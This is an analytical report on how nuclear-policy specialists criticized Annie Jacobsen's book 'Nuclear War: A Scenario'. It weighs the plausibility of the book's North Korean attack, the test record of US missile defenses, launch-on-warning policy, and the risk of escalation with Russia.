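# Expert criticism of Annie Jacobsen's Nuclear War: A Scenario

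## The book's scenario and the objections to its opening attack

*Nuclear War: A Scenario*, by the American journalist Annie Jacobsen, came out in March 2024. In it, North Korea makes a surprise nuclear attack on the United States, the United States retaliates, and Russia mistakes the retaliation for an attack on itself. Civilization is over 72 minutes after the first launch. The book reached number four on the New York Times nonfiction list and has appeared in fourteen languages. Most general reviewers admired it. Specialists in nuclear policy were more divided, and several think the opening attack is implausible because nobody in the story has a believable reason to start the war.

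Jacobsen presents the plot as fiction assembled from facts. She lists 47 people she interviewed, among them the former defense secretaries William Perry and Leon Panetta, and General Robert Kehler, who once headed Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Some 610 endnotes give her sources, many of them declassified papers. When she could not get the Army to state how long a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States, she found a figure of 26 minutes and 40 seconds in the personal archive of the physicist Herbert York. The specialists who read drafts included Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of missile defense; Hans Kristensen, who tracks the world's nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists; and Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the Obama White House. Such readers can catch a wrong flight time or procedure,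 but their help is much weaker evidence about whether North Korea would attack.

In this report, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a long-range missile launched from land. The American ICBM is the Minuteman III, which sits in a fixed silo. American submarines carry a different missile, the Trident. The power of a nuclear warhead is measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. Deterrence is the idea that no state will attack if it expects a ruinous reply. A "bolt from the blue" is a nuclear attack without a prior crisis or warning. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Sole authority is the American president's power to order a launch without anyone else's consent.

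The plot runs as follows.

| Minutes after first launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | North Korea fires one ICBM with a one-megaton warhead at Washington |
| 3 | The president learns of the launch |
| 9 | Four interceptors, missiles built to destroy an incoming warhead, all miss |
| 16–18 | Satellites detect a second missile, from a submarine 350 miles off California |
| 23 | A 300-kiloton warhead destroys the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, and the president orders 82 warheads onto North Korea |
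| 33 | The first warhead explodes over the Pentagon and kills more than a million people; Russia's early-warning satellites, called Tundra, overcount the American missiles |
| 43–45 | Russia launches about 1,000 warheads |
| 49–51 | The United States launches most of what it has left, at 975 targets in Russia |
| 52–55 | American warheads destroy North Korea, which sets off a weapon in orbit that wrecks the American power grid |
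| 72 | The last Russian warheads land |

Smoke from burning cities then blocks the sun, and five billion people die in the famine that follows.

### The reviewers

Tom Collina (2024), in *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes*, warmly recommends the book. He is a former policy adviser at the Ploughshares Fund, which finances arms-control work, and he wrote for Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association. He wants the United States to retire its ICBMs. Peter Huessy, of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, wants to keep and modernize them and regards the book as a rigged case against ICBMs and missile defense. Lawrence Freedman (2024), a British historian of nuclear strategy, approves of reminding people how insane a nuclear war would be but would have preferred a less overheated plot, he writes in *Military, Scientific, and Technological*, his Foreign Affairs review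 column.

Responsible Statecraft's *Cartoonish claims about nuclear war scenario are unhelpful* criticizes the opening attack most harshly. The online magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which argues for a less military American foreign policy, so the critic shares Jacobsen's fear of nuclear war. *Nuclear War* (2024) is a review of the book by Michael Ard, a retired CIA officer, in the agency's journal, Studies in Intelligence. In France, the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a defense research institute, published a note that used the book to ask whether nuclear war is possible. The note also questioned the book's technical assumptions and political framing.

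The objections can be sorted into technical and political ones. Technical objections are about whether the machines and procedures would work as described, such as whether a missile has the range or a satellite would detect it. Political objections are about whether people would make the choices in the plot, and what dispute would lead them to do so. Test records can often narrow a technical disagreement, while a political one depends on history, what a government has said and done, and a judgment of its interests. A scenario can be plausible in one respect but not the other, since a country may have every weapon in the story and no reason to fire any of them.

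### Why North Korea would attack

Jacobsen concedes that launching an unprovoked nuclear strike would be national suicide. In the first minute of her scenario, American analysts are puzzled that anyone would send a single missile, which cannot disable the United States and is sure to bring devastating retaliation. She writes that nobody knows why the North Korean leader attacked, though paranoia almost certainly played a part.

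The Responsible Statecraft reviewer finds this far too thin. Jacobsen describes how cruelly Kim Jong Un's government treats its people to show that he could be a madman, but the reviewer argues that cruelty doesn't indicate a wish to die. A ruler who lives in luxury while his subjects go hungry has every reason to want to stay in power, and nuclear weapons help him deter anyone who might remove him. The reviewer does think North Korea is dangerous, because its rulers know how weak they are at home and abroad and so have little room for error when they judge whether an attack is coming.

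Huessy, who agrees with the magazine about little else, asks why North Korea would attack with only two warheads when it knows the United States could destroy it in return. Opening with two is hard to explain, because North Korea has 50 nuclear weapons in the book. A leader who wanted to survive would fire none, and one who no longer cared about surviving would presumably fire as many as he could before the American weapons arrived. In his review, Ard calls the premise plausible because North Korea has the technical means and "just might be crazy enough to try it", but he concludes that its leaders still seem more committed to survival than to suicide.

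The available evidence about North Korean policy favors the critics. A law adopted in September 2022 allows nuclear first use, but only in circumstances such as an attack, or an imminent one, on the leadership or the nuclear forces. In an estimate released in 2023, the US National Intelligence Council judged that Kim would most likely continue to use his arsenal to coerce his neighbors. Both documents describe a government that expects to use nuclear weapons, if ever, during a confrontation, though they can't rule out that Kim could have a mental breakdown.

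Nuclear danger has usually arisen from an existing conflict. The Responsible Statecraft reviewer points to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which grew out of a contest between two governments that each felt threatened. Even the false alarm of 1983, when Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist, came at a time of rising military tension in Europe. Bunk's *Slave to the Bomb*, an essay on the book, lists occasions when American presidents contemplated striking first, and finds them more frightening than Jacobsen's plot. Truman considered atomic weapons in Korea, Nixon proposed nuclear bombing in Vietnam, and Carter weighed tactical nuclear weapons in 1980 in case the Soviet Union invaded Iran. These cases ranged from a passing remark to a written plan, and none ended in an attack, but all of them arose from a war or a feared invasion.

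Present-day worries follow the same pattern. In *A Timely Warning of the World's Demise*, a review for a British Army research center, Andrew Stewart traces the renewed interest in nuclear strategy largely to Vladimir Putin's threats over foreign military support for Ukraine. Those threats are meant to make other governments stop that support.

Another political objection concerns what the plot leaves out. Jacobsen ends by writing that the nuclear weapons, not North Korea, Russia, America or any other nation, were "the enemy of us all". A review in the New Statesman (2024) replies that one cannot separate the weapons from the militarism and imperialism around them. The Responsible Statecraft reviewer similarly argues that people build these weapons and plan to use them for human reasons, so a story without those reasons makes nuclear war seem like an asteroid strike, frightening to picture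 and impossible to prevent.

### An alternative: war by misreading

The same reviewer prefers *The 2020 Commission Report on the North Korean Attacks Against the United States*, a 2018 novel by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, written as an official inquiry. It also ends with North Korean nuclear weapons landing on the United States, but it begins with a South Korean airliner that malfunctions and strays off course. A North Korean radar crew mistakes it for a hostile bomber, and fighting breaks out on the peninsula. The Trump administration believes that threats will make North Korea stand down. Kim reads the threats as proof that a war to overthrow him has already started, and decides he must show strength to make the Americans back off.

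Each step toward war in Lewis's book is an ordinary mistake, and each character acts on a reason he could explain. This makes Lewis's Kim more believable than Jacobsen's. Readers can also learn from the story, because at several points a phone call or a more careful statement might have stopped the war. Jacobsen's plot has no events before the launch that anyone could have handled differently. Lewis's long chain of accidents is improbable as a whole, so his book is not a forecast either, but its war has the kind of cause that has produced real crises.

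### Factual slips

Collina mentions "a few errant facts" in the book without listing them. The Responsible Statecraft reviewer objects to Jacobsen's claim that the result was "nil" when the Clinton administration offered North Korea economic benefits to abandon its nuclear program. The reviewer is right. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, and North Korea kept its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon frozen under international inspection until the end of 2002. Each side fell short of its promises, and the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Jacobsen's error is odd because Perry, one of the people she consulted most, was defense secretary when the deal was signed. It also matters to the question of North Korea's motive in the scenario, because an eight-year freeze is evidence that its government bargains over its weapons.

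Critics have also made errors. Huessy writes that billions die in the book "within three days", perhaps misremembering its 72 minutes as 72 hours, but most of the deaths come later, from famine. He also writes that the United States responds with 82 ICBMs, when it actually fires 82 warheads, 50 on Minuteman missiles and 32 on eight Trident missiles.

### Whether North Korea has the weapons

Ard's statement that North Korea has the technical means is fair for the first missile but doubtful for the rest. North Korea has tested the Hwasong-17, the ICBM in the book, on very steep trajectories, and analysts calculate from those flights that it could reach any part of the United States. North Korea has not flown the missile at full range, so nobody outside the country knows whether its warhead would survive the descent.

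The one-megaton yield is somewhat implausible. North Korea's largest nuclear test, in September 2017, yielded between 100 and 250 kilotons by most estimates, though a few are higher. A 250-kiloton weapon would still destroy the Pentagon and the center of Washington. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the same damage would extend about 63 percent as far and cover about 40 percent of the area.

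The submarine attack is much harder to believe. In the book, the submarine fires a KN-23, a short-range missile, from 350 miles off California. A similar submarine-launched missile that North Korea tested in October 2021 flew about 370 miles, just far enough. The problem is the voyage, because North Korea's existing missile submarines are diesel-electric boats that must regularly take in air to recharge their batteries, and one would have to cross more than 5,000 miles of ocean that the American and Japanese navies watch closely. When North Korea launched a new missile submarine in 2023, South Korea's military doubted that it could operate normally. North Korean state media have since shown a nuclear-powered boat under construction, which could in time make the crossing more plausible. The book also assumes that this small missile can carry a 300-kiloton warhead, a larger yield than most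 estimates of North Korea's largest test. Ard grants that there is no defense against the attack if nobody detects the submarine beforehand.

This weakness matters more to the plot than the inflated yield does. The second missile convinces the fictional commanders that the attack is not an accident, and the president gives his order only after the explosion in California. Without the submarine, the Americans in the story would be deciding how to respond to a single missile.

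The weapon in orbit is the most speculative item. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage power lines and electronics over a very large area. North Korea has put satellites into orbit, and in 2017 its state media boasted that its hydrogen bomb could be used for a pulse attack. That year, a commission set up by the US Congress warned that such an attack was an existential threat. Peter Pry, the commission's chief of staff, is among Jacobsen's sources. There is no public evidence that North Korea has placed a nuclear weapon in orbit or tested one designed for a pulse attack. In the book, though, the pulse comes after Russia and the United States have fired at each other, so the war would happen without it.

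### Jacobsen's reasons

Michael Mechanic (2024), in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of ‘Nuclear War’*, published by Mother Jones and republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked her why she had chosen the madman scenario. She credited Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen bomb and advised the government for decades. Garwin told her that his greatest fear had always been an egotistical leader who would launch a nuclear weapon for reasons no one would ever know. In another interview, she quoted his phrase "nihilistic madman with a nuclear arsenal" and said she was convinced that he meant Kim.

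Garwin's opinion deserves weight, but he was naming the most dangerous case he could think of, not necessarily a likely one. A former assistant secretary of defense whom Jacobsen quotes did much the same in calling a bolt from the blue the thing everyone in Washington fears most. Jacobsen herself turned the unnamed madman into Kim. Her evidence for his recklessness is that North Korea, alone among nuclear states, does not announce its missile tests. It has given notice of some satellite launches, but its unannounced launches are still dangerous because each one forces American officers to work out within minutes whether it is an attack. They are little evidence, though, that Kim would order a suicidal attack. Jacobsen counts 100 North Korean missile launches between January 2022 and the spring of 2024, and none of them was an attack.

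Jacobsen left motives out on purpose. Her characters go by their job titles, and she has said she wanted a book that both peace activists and Pentagon officials could read, which a political explanation of the war might have prevented. She has also said that policy remedies fall outside her "lane as a journalist". This is a reasonable way to reach a wide audience, but the Responsible Statecraft complaint still holds, because readers learn a great deal about how missiles fly and almost nothing about what might prevent their launch.

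Collina offers the best defense. He admits that a mad king is highly unlikely and that some will call it "a thin reed on which to hang a whole book", but suggests that this may be Jacobsen's point. Deterrence has worked so far because leaders have understood that attacking a nuclear state is suicidal, and nothing guarantees that every future leader will. This is a sound argument that deterrence can fail for reasons outside anyone's control, and it does not depend on the leader being Kim. But it does not show how likely such a failure is, or whether the alternatives are safer. The economist Tyler Cowen, who counts the book among his favorites of its year, raised the question of alternatives with Jacobsen in Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities*. He thinks life is full of different kinds of madness, and the question is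 which of the available ones does the least harm.

The cause of a war affects its course, so the missing motive matters even if the book is read only as an account of what would follow a launch, which is the subject of most of its pages. Because there has been no crisis, Jacobsen's president is in the White House, unrehearsed, with six minutes to decide, and his government is not already talking to Moscow. After a week of fighting in Korea, he would probably have been briefed many times and his staff would have been talking to the Russians. Russian forces might also have been on higher alert and readier to believe the worst of what their satellites showed them.

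## Whether American missile defenses would fail as the book says

In the book, the missile bound for Washington burns out a little over four minutes after launch and releases a warhead and five decoys. One American interceptor misses, then three more in quick succession. The United States doesn't try to intercept the second missile, which is aimed at California. Huessy, in *Nuclear War Book Jacobson's Nuclear Confusion*, calls the four misses "rigged". Collina treats as fact that American defenses stand little chance against even a limited North Korean attack. The evidence is closer to Collina's view, but it doesn't show that the interceptors would certainly miss a lone missile.

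### From launch to collision

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system the United States has for defending its mainland against ICBMs. It has 40 interceptors in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and four at Vandenberg, a military base in California. "Midcourse" is the 20 to 30 minutes in which a warhead coasts through space, after the rocket burns out and before it falls back into the atmosphere.

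The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, gives the clearest public account of how an interception works. Satellites and radars detect the launch within a minute. When the engines burn out, the missile releases its warhead, along with the spent final stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys. Large radars track this cloud of objects, and computers predict where it will be minutes later. An interceptor flies toward that point at about 4.5 miles a second and releases a "kill vehicle", a device less than five feet long that carries no explosive.

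The kill vehicle's infrared sensor picks up the objects about a minute before impact, and only as points of light. An onboard computer compares them with stored data on how the warhead should look and selects one. Small thrusters steer the kill vehicle into the path of that object, and the force of the collision destroys the object.

Decoys can work in space because there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a foil balloon and a nuclear warhead follow the same path. An attacker can put the warhead inside one balloon and release several empty ones beside it. Air strips the balloons away only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion, far too late for an interceptor that works in space. American intelligence agencies think North Korea has probably developed countermeasures of some kind, though it has not shown them in a long-range test. Jacobsen's five decoys are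 therefore a reasonable guess.

None of this would help against the submarine's missile, even though the four interceptors at Vandenberg are only about 40 miles from the Diablo Canyon plant. The system is for missiles that fly more than 1,900 miles, and this one flies 350. The Army's THAAD batteries and the Navy's Aegis ships have shorter ranges and might have had a chance. Jacobsen said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Annie Jacobsen*) that every THAAD system is overseas. That appears to be wrong, since Collins (2026), the general who directs the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that some batteries are in the continental United States. But this doesn't change the outcome, because a battery at its home base in Texas would not protect the California coast.

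### The test record

The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in 20 attempts to hit a target since 1999, which matches the 55 percent success rate Jacobsen gives in the book. Huessy counters that American missile defenses have succeeded in nearly 84 percent of tests. His figure combines all the national and regional systems, most of which face slower missiles over shorter distances, so it is weak evidence of how well the interceptors in Alaska work.

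Even the 11 hits came under favorable conditions. Only two of the 20 tests used a target with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. They have never tried the system against several missiles at once. The Pentagon has consistently rated the tests as low in realism. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a public failure is embarrassing, so the agency has reasons to test rarely and under easy conditions. The Navy, by comparison, fires about five Trident missiles a year.

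The Pentagon's testing office concluded in 2024 that the missile defense system had shown it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all its planned sensors and command systems were available. Jacobsen's attack on Washington is close to that description. This finding would have been better evidence for Huessy to cite than his 84 percent figure.

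Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, about a single ICBM headed for Chicago, set off a public dispute over the interceptors' test record in October 2025. In the film, the interceptors miss, and the defense secretary complains that $50 billion has bought a coin toss. The Missile Defense Agency objected in an internal memo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted officials as writing that real results "tell a vastly different story" and that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused the Pentagon of dishonesty in a letter that cited the physicists' count of 20 tests (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

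Both percentages are accurate. The agency last missed in July 2013, then hit the target in four tests, in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2023. Four tests are too few to prove much, since a system that hits 55 percent of the time would still hit four in a row about 9 percent of the time. The 44 interceptors also carry three types of kill vehicle with different test records, so success with one type may not apply to the others. The interceptors may well have improved since 2013, but four hits in easy tests are poor evidence of how they would perform in a war.

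Former officials and analysts William Courtney and Peter Wilson take a middle position in RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025). They describe the test results as mixed and warn that even North Korea might be able to use decoys that would be hard for the interceptors to distinguish from warheads. They also think upgraded interceptors, guided by new sensors in space, would probably do better.

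### Postol and Iron Dome

Huessy (2024), in *Annie Jacobsen Gets It Wrong about Nuclear Deterrence*, also objects that Jacobsen dismissed missile defense because the physicist Theodore Postol told her it doesn't work. He points out that Postol was wrong about Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets.

He is very probably right that Postol was wrong about Iron Dome. In 2014 Postol argued from videos of smoke trails that its interceptors were approaching most rockets from the wrong angle and destroying perhaps 5 percent of them. The usual claim today is that Iron Dome disables 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it engages. That figure rests largely on Israeli official statements, but Postol's is hard to reconcile with years of low casualties under heavy fire. Postol's record is mixed, however. He was a leading critic of the claims made for the American Patriot system in the 1991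 Gulf War, and a congressional committee later found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Iraqi missiles.

Iron Dome has a very different job from a defense against ICBMs. It engages rockets that travel about 0.6 miles a second over distances of up to about 45 miles. Its interceptors explode near the rockets and spray them with shrapnel inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't work. An ICBM warhead moves through space about seven times as fast, and the kill vehicle has to strike it directly. A rocket that gets past Iron Dome explodes with the force of about 20 pounds of TNT, so stopping nine in ten is a great success, but a single nuclear warhead that gets through could destroy a city. Jacobsen told Conversations with Tyler that the comparison is "wrong science". She is right, though her explanation confused Iron Dome with THAAD and Aegis.

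Huessy could have made a stronger case using Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, and roughly half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defenses stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that such results are no evidence that a national shield would work. That goes a little too far, because two of the systems used, Israel's Arrow-3 and the Navy's SM-3, destroy missiles by hitting them in space. But Iran's missiles flew about 600 miles at less than half the speed of an ICBM warhead, and stopping them does not show that the American system could tell a warhead from good decoys.

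The case against the American system also rests on sources other than Postol. In 2012 a National Academies panel found that the system lacked features needed "against even limited threats". The American Physical Society's group, which included scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession. It concluded that the system's capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years. One of the group's leaders, Laura Grego, also works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of missile defense. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disputed the study's first edition. The physicists were less absolute than Jacobsen, allowing that the system might have some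 capability against a single missile with simple countermeasures.

### The odds of four misses

Jacobsen said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that her sources had given a range of one to four interceptors, and that generals who had run such scenarios confirmed her account. She said there would be no time to fire one, see whether it hit, and fire again, a tactic called "shoot-look-shoot". The American Physical Society expects crews to fire four or five at each suspicious object, so her figure of four is realistic. It also confirms that the military has never tested shoot-look-shoot. The midcourse phase may be long enough for a second attempt, but the sensors can't reliably show whether the first one destroyed the warhead.

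The book's timetable makes the shortage of time look worse than it is. In it, all four interceptors have missed by minute 9. By then the warhead would have covered less than 2,000 miles, and an interceptor launched when the missile's engines burned out would have covered less than 1,300. Fort Greely is about 3,800 miles from North Korea, so they could not yet have met. On the podcast, Jacobsen said the interceptors launch at about nine minutes, which is more plausible.

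How likely are four misses? If each interceptor hits 55 percent of the time, each misses 45 percent of the time. If the failures are also independent, meaning that one miss makes another no more likely, the chance that all four miss is

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent.

Real failures may not be independent. Four interceptors with the same design flaw could all miss for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all four. The chance of four misses is then

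0.20 + (0.80 × 0.04) ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent.

Decoys can raise the chance of failure much further. The missile in Jacobsen's scenario releases one warhead and five decoys. If the defense cannot tell them apart, sending its four interceptors at four different objects gives it a two-in-three chance of aiming at the warhead. Sending all four at one object lowers that chance to one in six.

| Assumption | Chance that the warhead gets through |
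|---|---|
| 55 percent hit rate, independent failures | 4% |
| The same, with a 20 percent chance of a shared flaw | 23% |
| Six identical-looking objects, one interceptor at each of four | 63% |
| Six identical-looking objects, all four interceptors at one | 84% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody outside the government knows how likely a shared flaw is or how good North Korea's decoys are. Even the 55 percent is uncertain, since 20 tests are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent. Still, the table shows that the disagreement depends on whether the defense could identify the warhead. Four misses would be the most likely result if it could not, and bad luck otherwise. Jacobsen's choice is therefore defensible, and calling it "rigged" is unfair, but she presents one possible outcome with more confidence than the evidence allows.

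Cowen put the chance of stopping a single missile at 20 percent and asked Jacobsen for her estimate. She declined to give one and said it was "all or nothing". She added that she had asked several former commanders of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, about the four misses, and none had told her it was untrue. Their lack of objection suggests that four misses are possible, but it doesn't show how probable they are.

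### The interceptor force and Golden Dome

The number of interceptors has not grown since the book appeared. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still lists 44. When Jacobsen told Fridman in March 2024 that work on better interceptors was on "strategic pause" because nobody could make them more effective, two companies were competing to develop a replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin the following month. Jacobsen may have meant an earlier redesign, which the Pentagon canceled in 2019. Each Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so it could attack several objects in the cloud. Collins expects the first flight tests of complete interceptors in 2029 and delivery in 2030.

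He also reported that the Space Force had taken over a new radar in Alaska, built to help tell warheads from decoys, and that the existing interceptors had been upgraded for the same purpose. These changes may have made the book's four misses somewhat less likely than they were in 2024, but it's hard to know by how much without a realistic test.

Golden Dome is a far larger plan, meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. Moric (2025) recounts in *Dome of Delusion* that President Trump was impressed by Israel's system and in January 2025 ordered an "Iron Dome for America", which he later renamed Golden Dome. Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*.

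Its most ambitious part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which would avoid the present system's main weakness by attacking a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release decoys. But the interceptors would circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them would be too far from North Korea to reach a missile in time. The American Physical Society calculates that the United States would need at least 400 in orbit to stop one liquid-fueled missile, the type in the book, and about 1,600 to stop a solid-fueled one, which burns out sooner. Ten missiles launched together would require ten times as many. In April 2026, Collins told Congress that his agency and the Space Force were still developing this layer.

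A better defense of Washington might not have prevented the war in the book. The president orders the attack on North Korea after the explosion in California, which the interceptors in Alaska could not have stopped. If one of them had hit the missile headed for Washington, the capital would have survived and the president might have had more time, but he would still have had to decide how to answer a nuclear attack on American soil.

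## Whether the American reply would lead to war with Russia

In Jacobsen's plot, a war with North Korea becomes a war with Russia in about 20 minutes, after American ICBMs bound for the North fly over Russia. Critics have objected to almost every step. The missiles' route is the hardest to justify, because submarines could have made the same attack without sending missiles over Russia.

### The president's six minutes

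Jacobsen told the podcast 80,000 Hours in July 2024 that the president would have about six minutes to decide, a figure she took from Ronald Reagan. Huessy objects that Reagan was making an offhand remark, not describing policy. Reagan's memoir supports Huessy, because the passage is about Soviet submarines off the East Coast, whose missiles could have hit the White House in six or eight minutes. An ICBM from North Korea would take about half an hour. Officers need part of that time to confirm the attack, brief the president and send out his order, and outside analysts often estimate that he would have about ten minutes to decide.

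The president in the book learns of the launch at minute 3 and gives his order 20 minutes later, at minute 23, and it is hard to see why he must decide even then. The usual argument for haste is that a large Russian attack could destroy the American ICBMs in their silos, so the president must "use them or lose them". One warhead headed for Washington threatens the president but none of the 400 silos, and Collina suggests that he could leave the city first and decide when he knew more.

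Jacobsen's claim that the president might be badly prepared is better supported. Panetta and Perry both told her that presidents tend to know little about nuclear war plans, and Panetta thought they almost preferred not to know. There have been exceptions, such as Jimmy Carter, who took part in nuclear exercises, and Reagan, who watched one. Even the Responsible Statecraft reviewer, who dislikes most of the book, agrees that leaders' lack of time is an important problem.

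### Launch on warning

Jacobsen says launch on warning is American policy. She relies mainly on Perry, who told her, "Once we know a missile is coming, we prepare to launch. Period." Huessy replies that no such policy exists. He writes that the president has a launch-under-attack option, which allows the use of ICBMs before, during or after an enemy strike and "requires nothing of the president". *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (Costlow, 2024) also calls it "one option among many".

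Official documents support Huessy's view. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the main public statement of policy when the book appeared, said that the United States could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, and that its ICBMs were not on hair-trigger alert. The 2018 review was a little more favorable to quick launches, but it too spoke of keeping "the option of launching those forces promptly", as quoted in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Jacobsen also reads Perry's words too strongly, since preparing to launch is not the same as launching.

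Part of the disagreement is about terms. The Pentagon has used "launch under attack" for a launch that comes after warning and before the first impact, although the phrase sounds as if warheads are already exploding. People who distinguish it from launch on warning usually mean that it requires better evidence. Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, who want to abolish the option, describe it in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* (2023) as a launch after "multiple, independent sensors" have detected an attack. Jacobsen, too, told Mechanic that radar has to confirm an enemy launch before the president is asked to respond. She and Huessy therefore agree on much of what the system allows, but differ over how free a president would be to wait.

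Perry has some support from General George Lee Butler, who commanded American nuclear forces in the early 1990s. Butler said after he retired that official policy had assumed the country could absorb a first attack, but that the military had built procedures that pushed the president strongly toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Jacobsen uses the military's phrase for such pressure, "jamming the president". Butler was describing forces built to fight the Soviet Union, and procedures may have changed, but his account is a good reason not to assume that the official wording fully describes how a president would decide.

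Defenders of the option answer that a president would lose little by waiting. He could let a warhead explode and still retaliate, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment article, however, argues that a president who believes he must launch at once or do nothing is more likely to make a disastrous mistake either way, and it proposes another choice, "decide under attack". In War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams, on whom Huessy relies, defend early launch as protection against a Russian strike on the silos. None of these arguments gives a president much reason to hurry when the attacker is North Korea.

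Collina points out that the president in the book orders the American reply only after a warhead has exploded in California, so it is not a launch on warning. Russia later does launch on warning, while the American missiles are still in flight, and the United States then does the same, firing at Russia before any Russian warhead has landed. If Russia had waited about ten more minutes, it would have seen the American warheads land in Korea.

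### Why 82 warheads

Jacobsen gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why the United States answers two missiles with 50 Minutemen and eight Tridents in her book. Jon Wolfsthal told her about a "damage limitation requirement", under which the president has to limit further harm to the United States. North Korea still has 48 nuclear weapons at this point, so destroying them quickly could save American cities. National security advisers told her to expect a reply of 80-odd weapons, and she found a similar estimate in the work of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading expert on nuclear command. She also cites the doctrine of "restoring deterrence" in the book, which Ard explains as hitting back with overwhelming force to change the enemy's decisions.

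These reasons are serious. North Korea does fire another ICBM in the book before the American warheads arrive, and the Department of Defense warned in its 2022 review that a North Korean nuclear attack would mean the end of the regime. But no public document requires 82 warheads, or any nuclear reply within minutes. Jacobsen herself quotes General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, telling CNN that the United States would answer one nuclear missile with one and two with two.

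She also described the reply as "escalate to deescalate", which she called a semi-official Pentagon term. American officials have mostly used that phrase for a supposed Russian plan to fire a few nuclear weapons and frighten NATO into backing down, so it is an odd description of the American reply, which is an attempt to destroy a government.

### The route over Russia

A coasting missile can't turn to avoid a country. Its path roughly follows a great circle, the shortest line between two points on a globe. From the missile fields in Wyoming to Pyongyang, that line is about 6,000 miles long and passes over western Canada, Alaska and the Russian Far East. Jacobsen says the Minuteman lacks the range to hit North Korea without crossing Russia. This is correct but slightly misleading, because North Korea is well within the missile's range of about 8,000 miles. Only the route that avoids Russia,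 the other way around the same circle, is too long, at about 19,000 miles. Hans Kristensen told her about the need to cross Russia, and Panetta confirmed it.

A submarine can move to a position where its missiles would not cross Russia. Some critics therefore say that American planners would use submarines alone, and Huessy has questioned the choice of ICBMs for the same reason. The book's own details support their case, since all eight Tridents come from one submarine in the Pacific. American missile submarines carry up to 20 missiles, so one boat could deliver 80 warheads with four on each missile.

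According to a critique on the defense website Warrior Maven, Jacobsen argues that submarines cannot launch within the six-minute window. Blair estimated that they could start launching about 15 minutes after the president's order, while ICBMs need as little as one minute. But submarines can be much closer to the target. In the book, the Tridents launch about ten minutes after the Minutemen, fly for 14 minutes and hit their targets first, so using ICBMs saves no time.

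Firing from a submarine would reveal its position and use up missiles that the United States might want for deterring Russia or China. The president's list of prepared options may also lack one that uses only submarines. Nobody outside the government can check this because, as Bunk notes in his essay, crucial parts of the launch procedures are secret.

Collina answers the critics that the bad choice may be Jacobsen's point, because "Humans make bad decisions all the time, especially in a crisis". This is true of a frightened president, but officers write his options in peacetime, when they have years to notice that a missile would cross Russia. The mistake in the book would be theirs as well as his, which is possible, but Jacobsen offers no evidence that they have made it. Collina proposes forbidding ICBM attacks that cross a nuclear-armed country other than the target, a rule that would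 be easy to adopt and would remove this route to war.

### What Russia would see

A surprise attack on Russia with only fifty missiles would make little sense, because Russia has about 300 ICBM launchers as well as submarines and bombers. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. Jacobsen's plot therefore depends on Russia's Tundra early-warning satellites overcounting the missiles and reporting hundreds. Simon Bennett (2025), who teaches risk management at the University of Leicester, finds this sequence plausible in his review for the Journal of Military and Strategic Studies.

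Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that it was "pure fantasy" to think Russia could determine a missile's path as well as the United States can. She said Russian satellites could mistake clouds or sunlight for rocket exhaust, and that Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, had conceded how dangerous this was. The 1983 error was of this kind, but it involved an older generation of satellites. Russia began launching Tundra satellites in 2015, and there is little public evidence about how often they are wrong.

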